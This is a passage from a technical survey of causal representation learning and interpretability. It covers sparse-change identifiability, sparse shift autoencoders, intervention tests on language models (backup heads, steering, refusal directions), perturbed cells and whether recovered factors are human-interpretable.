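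In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) use the sparse coordinates as an intermediate step. Their data are pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention on at most one factor. Everything else that affects the system, such as the local effect here, stays the same unless the intervention overrides it. Their encoder first finds "noise encodings", which here correspond to altitude and the local effect. They prove that an intervention changes only the noise encoding of the factor it targets.

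A second function converts the noise encodings into the causal variables. It relies on perfect interventions, which set a factor without regard to its causes. If a thermostat sets the temperature at random, the new temperature does not depend on altitude. The new local effect does, because reaching 18 degrees requires a local effect of 4 at 1 km but 10 at 2 km. The learner can therefore recover temperature by looking for a quantity whose new value is independent of everything before the intervention.

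Brehmer and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that also modelled sparse changes but assumed independent factors.

| Data | Disentanglement, causal method | Disentanglement, baseline | Baseline's accuracy in identifying interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two simulated variables | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| Images of objects under a spotlight | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Images of a robot arm and connected lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

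On the robot images, the baseline always identified the target of the intervention, but its coordinates were badly mixed. We would expect this if it had learned something like the noise encodings. So detecting which factor changed is weak evidence that a coordinate measures that factor.

The repair works only if all single-factor interventions occur and each is perfect, meaning that the changed factor no longer depends on its usual causes. If a heater adds a random amount to the existing temperature, the new temperature still depends on altitude, so temperature plus any multiple of altitude fits equally well. The method also had difficulty when the lights were either on or off instead of varying in brightness, and its results worsened beyond about 10 variables. It also does not suit biographies of different people, because they differ in far more ways than one intervention would change.

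Other theorems exclude the problem by assumption. Lachapelle and colleagues require the factors at each moment to be independent given the past, which rules out instantaneous effects:

p(factors now | past) = p(factor 1 now | past) × p(factor 2 now | past) × …

If a camera takes one picture an hour, altitude and temperature will seem to change together, so the assumption will fail. Taking pictures more often may fix this. Ahuja and colleagues consider only the moments just before and after a perturbation.

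The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) of Joshi and colleagues allows statistically dependent concepts, but it requires some pairs in which altitude changes and temperature doesn't, and the equation above almost never produces them.

Researchers may still be able to recover groups of factors when interventions don't meet some of the standard assumptions. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) replaces several assumptions about the strength, coverage and variety of interventions with weaker ones, but guarantees only that groups of factors are separated.

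### Concepts that need several dimensions

Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is another 51.4 degrees around, moving from Monday to Tuesday adds (−0.38, 0.78), but moving from Tuesday to Wednesday adds (−0.85, 0.19), so no single steering vector can move every day to the next. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is far outside the circle and still closest in direction to Thursday.

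Changing the day changes one concept, but it usually changes both coordinates. The lines joining the 21 possible pairs of days point in seven directions, with three pairs in each. Any two axes can match at most two of these directions, so at most six pairs change only one coordinate. There are 21 equally good ways to choose the two directions, so a learner can't choose between them by counting changed coordinates.

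One symptom of failure is that different runs find the same plane but different axes within it. Another is that two coordinates nearly always change together, and plotting one against the other shows a ring. The researcher should then treat the plane as one block. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) gives several conditions for recovering whole subspaces. It defines the subspaces by how factors act on the observations, so the factors can be statistically dependent.

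Other curves are easier to handle. Suppose a model encodes the strength t of a concept as (t, t²). Raising t from 0 to 1 adds (1, 1), while raising it from 1 to 2 adds (1, 3). An SSAE, whose encoder is linear, will treat this as two concepts that always change together. A neural encoder like that of Goyal and colleagues can straighten the curve and return t. It can't do the same for a full circle, because any continuous function from a circle to a line gives the same value to at least one pair of opposite points.

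Even perfect interventions may not identify circular factors, whose values wrap around like the days of the week. Suppose an online shop records the weekday of each order and of its delivery. In one description, the order day and shipping time determine the delivery day, and an intervention sometimes sets the delivery day at random. In the other, the order day and shipping time are separate factors, and an intervention sometimes sets the shipping time at random. If shipping time also wraps around, so that eight days counts as one, and all seven values are equally likely, the two descriptions produce exactly the same pairs of observations.

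Brehmer and colleagues give a continuous version of this counterexample. A uniform distribution on a circle stays the same under any rotation, even when the angle depends on another factor. A smooth distribution on a line has only two such symmetries, leaving it alone and reversing it, and a smooth function can't switch between them as the other factor changes. Factors with several dimensions have many symmetries, so the theorem does not extend to them either.

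### The wrong number of coordinates

**More varying concepts than dimensions.** Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), like the dictionary in the earlier example of sparse codes. Differences between activations are ambiguous in the same way. If two concepts can change at once, no encoder can always identify which ones changed, however much data it has. The direction of the change is enough to identify the concept only if concepts always change one at a time. An SSAE assumes that this problem never arises, so the researcher should choose pairs that hold more concepts fixed.

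**Too few coordinates.** Suppose two factors have perpendicular directions of equal length, and their changes have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. A linear encoder and decoder with a single coordinate can explain 62.5% of the variance if the coordinate tracks one factor, and 75% if it tracks their sum, so training will produce the mixture. The symptom is a large reconstruction error that falls sharply when the researcher adds another coordinate.

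For behaviour classes, the log-odds offer a way to estimate the right number in advance. In the income example, the log-odds of the other three classes against the low class are

high: 20 × occupation,
middle male: 10 × occupation + 5 × gender,
middle female: 10 × occupation − 5 × gender.

The first log-odds is the sum of the other two, so the three vary in only two dimensions, matching the two factors. A researcher can estimate the log-odds using a predictor without a narrow encoder in front of it. If they vary in the maximum number of dimensions, which is one fewer than the number of classes, there may be further factors that we could detect only with more classes.

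**Too many coordinates.** An SSAE with spare coordinates can split one concept across two of them. Training limits the sum of absolute changes rather than the number of coordinates that change, and splitting a change of 1 into changes of 0.5 in two parallel coordinates leaves the sum the same. In theory, limiting the number would leave a spare coordinate at zero, where it does little harm. On real activations, spare coordinates lowered the MCC but improved steering, as the previous section described.

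Joshi and colleagues also tested a data set in which 135 concepts varied, with at most three changing in any pair. The SSAE still separated the concepts reasonably well when it had more than 135 coordinates, while the MCC of a version without sparsity fell sharply. Researchers can remove coordinates that never change or that closely duplicate others.

**Guessing two-factor changes when only one factor changes.** Suppose the true changes are (2, 0) and (0, 3), and the learner represents them as (1, 1) and (1, −1). The learned coordinates are

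ẑ₁ = z₁/2 + z₂/3 and ẑ₂ = z₁/2 − z₂/3.

The fit is perfect even though both coordinates mix the factors. The held-out test from earlier doesn't detect the mixing, because it rejects an encoder only when too many coordinates change, and here two may change.

Plotting further changes within the block reveals the error. Every change in z₁ lies on the line through (1, 1), and every change in z₂ lies on the line through (1, −1). If many distinct changes fall on two lines, the researcher can use those lines as the new axes. It is therefore safer to try one-sparse guesses first, check them on held-out changes, and allow two-factor changes only if the check fails.

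### Changes that are only mostly sparse

Real data will rarely satisfy any of these conditions exactly, and a theorem that assumes they hold exactly may not apply to data that nearly satisfy them. *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2024) shows that some identifiability results fail under arbitrarily small violations when the permitted mixing functions can approximate every continuous invertible function. A wrong solution may use a mixing function outside the permitted class, but some permitted function approximates it so closely that no realistic amount of data could distinguish the two.

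They demonstrated this with two Gaussian factors and a piecewise linear mixing function that approximated a rotation whose angle depended on the distance from the centre. In theory, the factors were identifiable up to a linear transformation. They started training at the true solution, but the network moved away from it and learned a simple rotation of the data.

Buchholz and Schölkopf also warn that theorems for analytic functions may not carry over to functions that are merely smooth. The values of an analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere, whereas a smooth function can do almost anything outside that region. Ahuja and colleagues' proof of affine recovery relies on this property of analytic functions, so it may be fragile.

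More positive results exist for other assumptions. Buchholz and Schölkopf prove approximate recovery for independent, non-Gaussian factors when the mixing nearly preserves small distances and angles. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, study data in which different parts of an observation remain related even after accounting for the factors. In a chest X-ray, for example, how deeply the patient breathed in affects many regions of the image. Their error bound has the form

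error ≤ (κ × violation + κ̂ × estimated model's violation) / c.

Here κ and κ̂ measure how much the calculation amplifies errors, and c measures how clearly differences in factor values show up in the data. The bound applies to the factors as a group, up to an invertible transformation. Li and colleagues leave an approximate result for individual factors to future work.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that a broad class of models learns the same representation on every run, within a tolerance. It treats matching the true factors as a separate property that requires further assumptions about the data.

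None of these results bounds the error in each coordinate when changes are only approximately sparse. For the shifts that Ahuja and colleagues study, however, the proof of affine recovery does not use sparsity, so that guarantee still holds in full if the shifts are constant and varied enough. Approximate sparsity instead makes the separation of the factors worse.

Suppose each change leaks slightly into the other factor, so that the true changes are (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1), while the learner represents them as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Solving for the coordinates gives

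ẑ₁ = (z₁ − 0.1z₂)/0.99 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − 0.1z₁)/0.99.

Each coordinate contains about 10% of the wrong factor. If the factors are independent and have equal variance, the MCC is still 0.995. More generally, let F be the matrix of leaks, each measured as a fraction of the intended change, and let f be the most that F can stretch a vector. If f is less than 1, the unwanted mixing is at most f/(1 − f).

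With many factors, small leaks can add up. Suppose there are 20 factors, and raising any one by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.05. Then f is 0.95, so the bound is of little use, and the MCC falls to 0.42. The MCC is low because each change raises the sum of all the factors by only 0.05, so the data contain little information about that sum. If the signs of the leaks vary at random, the MCC is typically about 0.98. A researcher who can choose the changes should therefore avoid side effects that all have the same sign.

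Changes can also be mostly sparse in that most pairs are exactly sparse and the rest are dense. Methods that count changed coordinates can tolerate the dense pairs if their changes vary enough, as in the example of the cup that slides on its tray.

Noise causes more trouble for such methods, because even a tiny amount makes every coordinate change in every pair. The number of changed coordinates is then the same for all encoders. Ignoring changes below a threshold makes it possible to tell encoders apart again, but the threshold has to be larger than the noise and smaller than most real changes.

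More data can reduce the effect of noise. If a single-factor change has size 1 and the noise at right angles to it has a standard deviation of 0.1, one pair determines the factor's axis to within about 6 degrees. Averaging 100 pairs known to share the same change reduces the error to about 0.6 degrees. But averaging does not remove a leak that occurs in every pair, so the learned axes can be stable across data sets and still be wrong.

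## Testing whether changes are sparse in real systems

Learned coordinates can fit the data, recur on every run and still be wrong, so a researcher also needs to test them by intervening on the network. Intervening requires a decoder, which SAEs and SSAEs have.

### A test procedure

1. Choose a behaviour, sort the responses into classes, and collect inputs from every class, including some near the boundaries between classes.
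2. Change each candidate factor alone, at several strengths within its natural range.
3. Change factors in pairs and then in larger sets. For each input, record every minimal set, meaning a set that changes the class although no smaller part of it does.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with control directions of the same length and number.
5. Fit the encoder again from other random starts, and check that the same factors form the minimal sets.
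6. Measure the effect of each change on other behaviours.

The permissive and cautious models from the previous section show why sets matter. Both refuse a request that has a dangerous subject and a harmful intention, but the cautious model would also refuse if only one were present.

| Model | Make the subject safe | Make the intention harmless | Do both | Minimal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Answers | Answers | Answers | {subject}, {intention} |
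| Cautious | Refuses | Refuses | Answers | {subject, intention} |

For the cautious model, changing one factor at a time would suggest that neither matters. For the permissive model, changing either factor alone is enough, which Goyal and colleagues' assumption rules out. A researcher therefore has to record how small the minimal sets are, which factors they contain, and whether all inputs have the same sets.

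Searching through many sets also produces false positives. Twenty coordinates form 190 pairs. If each random pair of directions has a 2% chance of changing the behaviour, and the pairs are independent, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 190 will do so. The best set of learned coordinates should therefore be compared with the best set from an equally long search through controls.

The controls should also have the same number of dimensions as the concept being tested. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how concepts develop during training, used a baseline that would also suit intervention tests. On average, a random subspace with k of the d dimensions captures a share k/d of the total squared length of any collection of vectors. A concept that occupies ten dimensions should therefore do better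 than ten random dimensions, not just one. Wang and colleagues also subtracted the result for a control task with random labels, to remove the performance a probe can gain by memorising words.

### Minimal sets in image classifiers

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) automated the search for minimal sets in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They started with a vocabulary of 150 to 300 words for each classifier and used CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, to find a direction for each word. They then erased chosen concepts from the classifier's activations.

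They looked for two kinds of minimal set of concepts. Erasing a contrastive set changes the classifier's decision. An abductive set is enough to preserve the decision when every other concept in the vocabulary is erased. In one example with images of ships, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed the decision, while keeping only "harbour" preserved it.

With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, and checking one set can require trying every combination of the other concepts. Canizales and colleagues reduced the second problem to one check per set by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the decision away from the original one. They report evidence for this assumption, but it fails if some concepts count against the decision.

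For each of four groups of images, such as correctly classified cars, there was at least one erasure method for which five or fewer minimal sets of concepts covered every image. Sets of one or two concepts applied to more images than larger sets did. This suggests that changing a decision often requires changing only one or two concepts.

However, small sets had an advantage. Three hundred words form 44,850 pairs but almost 4.5 million triples, so we would expect a given triple to recur less often. One of the three search algorithms also did not search for sets larger than pairs.

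An image could have many minimal sets. With the same erasure method, correctly classified cars had an average of 3.5 to about 1,600 contrastive sets per image, depending on the search algorithm. Some of these sets may be near-duplicates, because words such as "boat" and "harbour" overlap in meaning. But if they are separate factors, then several different factors can produce the same change, which violates Goyal and colleagues' assumption even though the changes are sparse.

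### Backups and counterweights

Removing one part of a network can have little effect because other parts compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended this to individual attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and found that the compensation was imperfect and noisy.

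Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied a well-known example in GPT-2. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help write the correct name. The model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

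Testing heads one at a time would miss these backups, since they do little while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of individual components in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore ranked components by

growth = effect of removing the component after removing the main set − effect of removing it with the main set in place.

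This ranking scored 0.941 for identifying the eight backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.665.

As a stricter control than removing random heads, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the main set in depth, damage to the behaviour and overall effect on the output. When they removed these sets instead, the ranking scored only 0.40. The backups' growth therefore depends on which heads are missing and is not a general response to damage.

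The main heads and the backups all help to write the same name, so they may carry copies of one factor rather than separate concepts. Deleting part of the network is also different from changing a factor's value. If a researcher replaces the value before any of the heads read it, the backups will receive the new value too and have nothing to compensate for.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer another explanation of self-repair. They argue that the compensating components already work against the main one in the intact model. Removing the main component's signal releases this opposition, which looks as if a backup has switched on.

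They tested this on four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. They varied the strength λ of the signal in the main neurons, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. For each other component, they fitted a straight line:

contribution to the correct verdict = own contribution + γ × λ.

Suppose a component's own contribution is 1 and γ is −3. It contributes −2 in the intact model, 1 when the signal is removed and 4 when the signal is reversed. A researcher who compared only the first two cases would see the component switch from counting against the verdict to counting for it.

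Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which acted as counterweights, and positive for the other 16, which reinforced the main signal. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond full reversal.

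The procedure uses several intervention strengths because a dormant backup should not respond until the signal falls below some level, whereas a counterweight responds in proportion. In the GPT-2 example, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach responded in proportion, and all seven were counterweights. So at least some apparent backups in that circuit seem to be active all the time.

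### Few neurons and few concepts

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, searched for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "the parents are". They studied neurons in the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which process each position in a text separately, and found a set of about 200 that produced almost all of the behaviour. Replacing the activations of all the other neurons with their averages preserved almost all of the agreement, while replacing the activations of the 200 almost eliminated it.

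These 200 neurons are a tiny fraction of the model's total, but all 200 correspond to one concept, namely whether the subject is singular or plural. The number of parts per concept varies widely between studies.

| Behaviour | Parts involved | Concept that differs between the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | About 200 neurons | Singular or plural subject |
| True or false verdict | One or two neurons for 53–57% of the effect | Whether the statement is true |
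| Completing a sentence with a name | Three heads and eight backups | Which name is correct |

The number of parts also depends on what one counts as a part. For the same model and behaviour, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times larger when they used the numbers that each MLP layer outputs instead of the neurons inside it.

A small circuit can also contain several concepts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama has to identify the state as Texas before it can output Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons for this question and sorted 23 of them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Changing the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top output. For example, when the Texas group was suppressed, the model output the capitals of other states.

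Changing a single neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This change is sparse in neurons and may also be sparse in concepts, but neither implies the other. In the income example from the first section, the two neurons are a₁ = occupation + gender and a₂ = occupation − gender. Raising a₁ alone by 1 raises both occupation and gender by 0.5, and changing gender alone changes both neurons.

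### When a real factor seems to do nothing

An intervention can also fail because of the context. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied this with 50 concepts in four language models. For a small step v in activation space, they approximated the change in the total probability of the words that express a concept as

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Jv is the change the step makes to the model's score for each possible next token, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three terms capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures whether the step affects the output at all. Responsiveness measures whether the context allows the concept's probability to change. Alignment measures whether the step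 favours the concept's tokens over others.

Responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the current total probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when q is one half but about 0.01 when q is one in 10,000, so the same capacity and alignment would have an effect about 50 times smaller.

Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 16,000 texts. The effect of steering was 84% smaller when only capacity was low than when all three terms were high, and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept. So if an intervention fails on a few prompts, that is weak evidence that a factor is irrelevant, and researchers should include inputs where the behaviour is not already almost certain or almost impossible.

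Their results also show a problem with using random directions as controls. The output was sensitive to relatively few directions, typically an effective number of 23 to 47 depending on the model, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions. Steering vectors made by averaging differences between texts had 90% more capacity than random directions. Even a vector for the wrong concept may therefore disturb the output more than a random one, so researchers should also compare the candidate with vectors for unrelated concepts.

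The direction that best promoted a given concept changed greatly with context. In most of the models, the best directions for two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, and a direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the local direction's alignment. This is a problem for SSAEs, which assume that changing a concept always adds the same vector. But Shafran and Geva looked for the directions that most increase the probability of certain words, and these depend on which words fit the sentence. They may differ from the directions in which the model represents the concept, so the result is stronger evidence against universal steering vectors than against single factors.

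### Whether concepts can change independently

The last step of the procedure checks for side effects. Mueller and colleagues found that steering one concept with an SAE often changed others too, which they measured with two scores. Selectivity divides a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on other concepts. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the other features' effects on that concept.

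Across two language models and three kinds of autoencoder, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62, and average independence from 0.21 to 0.42. These scores make individual side effects look larger than they are because they add many together. Each feature could affect seven to nine values of other concepts, such as past tense or positive sentiment. A selectivity of 0.30 therefore means that a typical side effect is a little under half the size of the intended effect, which is still far from independent control.

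The best individual features did much better, with selectivity as high as 2.74 for one SSAE on Pythia-70M, so changes that mostly affect one concept are sometimes possible. That SSAE also had the highest average, 0.62, but SSAEs showed no such advantage on Gemma-2-2B.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. The combined effect closely matched the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of 0.93 to 1.00. This doesn't show that the features are separate, because effects add up under any linear mixing. In the 45-degree rotation from the first section, raising u₁ by 1 raises both z₁ and z₂ by 0.71, while raising u₂ by 1 lowers z₁ and raises z₂ by the same amount. Raising both gives the sum of these changes, even though each coordinate mixes the two factors equally. Measuring side effects can reveal such mixing.

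### How many factors control refusal

Refusal is the most disputed case. Early work found that one direction was enough to control whether a language model refuses, as recounted in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025). *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises later work from 2025 that identified families of directions, each of which can control refusal.

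In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and related behaviour, including declining harmful requests, declining tasks beyond the model's abilities and asking for missing information. The categories had different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet all the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. They differed mainly in their effect on how the model refused. The direction for safety refusals also did not fully account for the other categories.

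Zhao and colleagues found that three models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. When a model wrongly refused a harmless request, its representation of harmfulness usually still resembled the one it had for other harmless requests. When the team asked the models whether requests could cause harm, intervening on the harmfulness representation changed the answers, whereas intervening on the refusal representation tended not to.

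| Finding | Implication for one-factor changes |
|---|---|
| One direction is sufficient | Changing one factor may be enough, but other factors may work too |
| Many directions are each sufficient | None is necessary, unless they all act through the same later factor |
| Different directions change the refusal rate equally | One factor may decide whether to refuse, and others how |
| Harmfulness and refusal are separate | There are at least two factors, and one normally influences the other |

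The single direction could represent the decision to refuse rather than the reasons for it. Sorting responses into refusals and answers leaves only one log-odds to explain. If that log-odds is roughly linear in the activations near the output, some direction there will change it, however many concepts the model used earlier. To count the reasons for refusing, a researcher has to intervene earlier in the network or sort the responses into finer classes.

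Separate representations of harmfulness and refusal are better evidence for several factors. But a model usually refuses because a request is harmful, so changing harmfulness tends to change refusal too, just as changing altitude changes temperature. A learner that prefers sparse changes might therefore recover harmfulness and, in place of refusal, the model's tendency to refuse more or less than the harmfulness warrants. Harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful ones that it answers are especially useful, because they show harmfulness and refusal changing separately.

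Zhao and colleagues found that the direction for harmfulness varied between kinds of risk, so harmfulness may itself need several dimensions. In their refusal study, Goyal and colleagues interpreted one of their two coordinates as harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues' results make it more plausible that models represent harmfulness, but not that a single coordinate can capture it.

### Perturbed cells

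In cell biology, researchers can make the changes themselves, by switching off a gene or adding a chemical, and they know which perturbation each cell received. They then count the RNA transcripts of thousands of genes in each cell. A perturbation that alters the activity of many genes may affect only a few underlying biological processes, so a change that looks dense in the measurements may be sparse in the factors.

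Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, built this assumption into a model called sVAE+. Each factor represents the activity of a process. For a perturbation a and factor i, the model assumes

zᵢ ~ Normal(μ, 1) if a affects factor i, and zᵢ ~ Normal(0, 1) otherwise.

Training estimates which factors each perturbation affects and the size μ of each shift. Effects are rare under the model's prior. With K perturbations, the average probability that a given perturbation affects a given factor is 1/(K + 1) before training, or about 1% for 100 perturbations.

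Lopez and colleagues tested this on simulated cells, for which they knew the true factors, and on two large gene-perturbation data sets. On the real data, models that assumed sparse shifts did better than the others on a transfer task, which required applying what they had learned to new perturbations. *Modelling Cellular Perturbations with the Sparse Additive Mechanism Shift Variational Autoencoder* (2023) extends the approach with shifts that add together.

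The transfer result is better evidence for sparsity than the sparse effects the model returns, because the model is built to favor sparsity. Transfer resembles the held-out test of Ahuja and colleagues, which checks whether the learned coordinates also describe new changes simply. But the true biological factors are unknown, and a model can transfer well with coordinates that do not match them. The sparsity assumption may also help just by preventing the model from fitting noise.

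### A light tunnel with known causes

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical system whose true factors they controlled. The system is a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera, light sensors and two rotating polarisers, filters that dim the light depending on the angle between them. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarisers. The team trained a model with the true values as labels and confirmed that the images contain enough information to recover all five.

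The team tested methods from three families. One family requires data from interventions on each factor separately, so the team collected 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, each of which shifted the mean of its target. They then repeated the test on images from a simulator without noise.

| Images | MCC | Average errors in the learned causal graph |
|---|---|---|
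| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |

On the real images, the method also produced very different causal graphs across its five training runs. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the main reason was noise from the tunnel's flickering light and sensor errors, because the method assumes that the factors completely determine each image.

None of the methods consistently recovered the factors from the real data, and most failed on the simulated data too. One method was designed to find factors shared by different sets of measurements, such as images and sensor readings. It failed to separate the two polariser angles, even though one set was a sensor reading that tracked one of the angles almost perfectly.

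The team designed the tunnel interventions to change one mechanism at a time, so the failure shows that a method can miss the true factors even when the changes are sparse. Poor or unstable results in a language model therefore do not prove that its changes are dense. To help determine whether the method or the sparsity assumption is at fault, a researcher can also test the method on artificial data with known sparse changes and realistic noise. If the method fails on those data too, its failure on the language model is weak evidence about whether the model's behaviour depends on few factors.

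## Judging whether the recovered factors are human-interpretable

Even if a method recovers the factors of an assumed high-level model, people may not recognise them. Goyal and colleagues' term "causal differentiating concept" blurs the distinction between factors and quantities people recognise, because their definition does not mention people. Earlier examples included both factors that people would not recognise and recognisable quantities that were not factors.

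| | People recognise it | People don't recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| A true factor | Gender in the income example | A variable that the network uses but nobody has named |
| Not a true factor | The cup's position relative to its tray | Occupation minus gender |

The theorems are about the rows of this table, not the columns. They also assume that a high-level model of the right form exists, which is partly trivial because, if every class has nonzero probability, we can always use the log-odds of the classes against a reference class as the factors. The probabilities then fit Goyal and colleagues' formula exactly, whatever the network does. But these log-odds only restate the network's behaviour. The model explains something only if it has few factors and each can change the class by itself, and even then people may have no names for the factors.

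### The premise that connects factors to concepts

Treating recovered factors as concepts assumes that human concepts are the variables that change separately. One reason to believe this is that a word is most useful when it names something that can vary while other things stay the same. If every red object were round and every round object red, we would have little use for two words. Language models also learn from text people wrote, so the variables that help predict this text probably overlap with the distinctions people make. However, most tests of recovery use concepts the experimenters chose in advance, so they can't show how often a network's factors have names.

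Causal variables don't always match the concepts people use. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about these processes and talk about redness instead. A network may also have useful variables that people lack words for. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi and colleagues, cites work in which chess grandmasters improved by learning concepts from the program AlphaZero.

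Some human concepts rarely change separately. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour. As in the earlier example of altitude and temperature, a learner may then replace the colour with the part of it that temperature doesn't explain, which people have no word for.

Which variables change separately also depends on the data. If every honest answer in a data set is also formal, a coordinate that tracks honesty could equally well be named "formality". Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which seem identical until someone brings a magnet near them. The premise is a reasonable guide to where recognisable factors might be, but each factor's name still has to be tested separately.

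### Interpretability for a particular person

Marconato and colleagues define interpretability relative to a particular person. For example, a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. Marconato and colleagues imagine that the person has a knob for each concept they use. The person turns one knob at a time and watches the learned coordinates. If they can see which coordinate changes, they can give it the concept's name.

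This works if each coordinate depends on a single human concept, apart from noise, and meets two conditions:

1. While that concept is fixed, the coordinate doesn't respond to forced changes in other concepts.
2. As the concept increases, the average value of the coordinate always rises or always falls.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. The second is an extra requirement. For example, a coordinate that is 1 for high-income occupations, 3 for middle-income ones and 2 for low-income ones is disentangled and loses no information, but a person would probably misread the order. Recovering the factors up to permutation and scaling rules out this kind of scrambled order. So does recovering a continuous factor up to a continuous, invertible function, because such a function either always increases or always decreases.

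A larger problem is that the theorems are about whether the coordinates match the true factors, while the knobs control human concepts. If an apple's redness depends on several biological factors, turning the redness knob may change several coordinates. No single one of them represents redness, even if the encoder has recovered the biological factors perfectly.

Factors are also harder to interpret when the concepts they represent cause one another. If someone heats a piece of metal until it glows, correct representations of its temperature and colour will both change. But if someone changes the temperature coordinate inside a network, the colour coordinate will stay the same unless the network has a causal link between the two. Without that link, a person who relied on the coordinates' names would wrongly expect the colour coordinate to change.

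Marconato and colleagues distinguish alignment, which is whether the extracted concepts match a person's concepts, from faithfulness, which is whether they reflect the network's own representation. Neither implies the other. They also argue that alignment makes it easier to match concepts to a representation. Matching ten yes-or-no concepts could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples if the representation mixes them, but one intervention per concept is enough if it is aligned.

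Their theoretical framework leaves open the psychological question of how simple the relation between a concept and a coordinate has to be. They suggest user studies because the answer depends on what people know and can follow. They don't require perfect alignment, since people often communicate successfully with words they understand slightly differently.

### Starting from the concepts that people want

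In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) let a person specify the concepts first. The person collects a base data set, such as pictures of objects, then filters it, for instance to keep only dark red objects.

In their model, a function f turns a hidden vector z into a picture. The function must be differentiable and give different vectors different pictures. A simple concept is a direction a, and its value in a picture is a · z. Filtering for the value b, with some noise, changes the density of z from p(z) to

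p_b(z) ∝ p(z) × q(b − a · z),

where q is the density of the noise. The two sets of pictures share the same f, so its effect cancels when we divide one density by the other. What remains is proportional to q(b − a · z). If the noise is Gaussian, the logarithm of this ratio is a constant minus a multiple of (b − a · z)².

Comparing the base set with the dark red set therefore shows how far each picture is from dark red, but not in which direction. A third set, filtered for pale red, gives the direction, because the difference between the two squared terms is linear in a · z.

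This matches the general theorem, which, under mild assumptions, requires n + 2 data sets for n simple concepts. That number doesn't depend on the size of z, which may be far larger than n. The learner recovers the values of the chosen concepts up to order, scale and offset, and nothing else about z. Rajendran and colleagues don't assume that z is the true mechanism behind the data.

This approach makes the results easier to recognise, but it can't discover factors that nobody thought to filter for. In the income example, it would need biographies filtered by gender and occupation, which is close to the labelling that Goyal and colleagues wanted to avoid, and it would not reveal that the model also responds to, say, the person's university. The filter may also select for something unintended. Correlations in the base set are harmless, but if someone collects dark red pictures mainly by looking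 for apples, the recovered direction will partly track apples.

### Flexible encoders can fit almost any model

A recognisable factor may still play no part in the network's computation. Researchers often test this with interchange interventions. They use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to turn an activation into new coordinates. They then replace one coordinate with its value from another input, convert the result back into an activation and run the rest of the network. If the outputs match those of a high-level model after the corresponding replacements, they conclude that the network implements that model.

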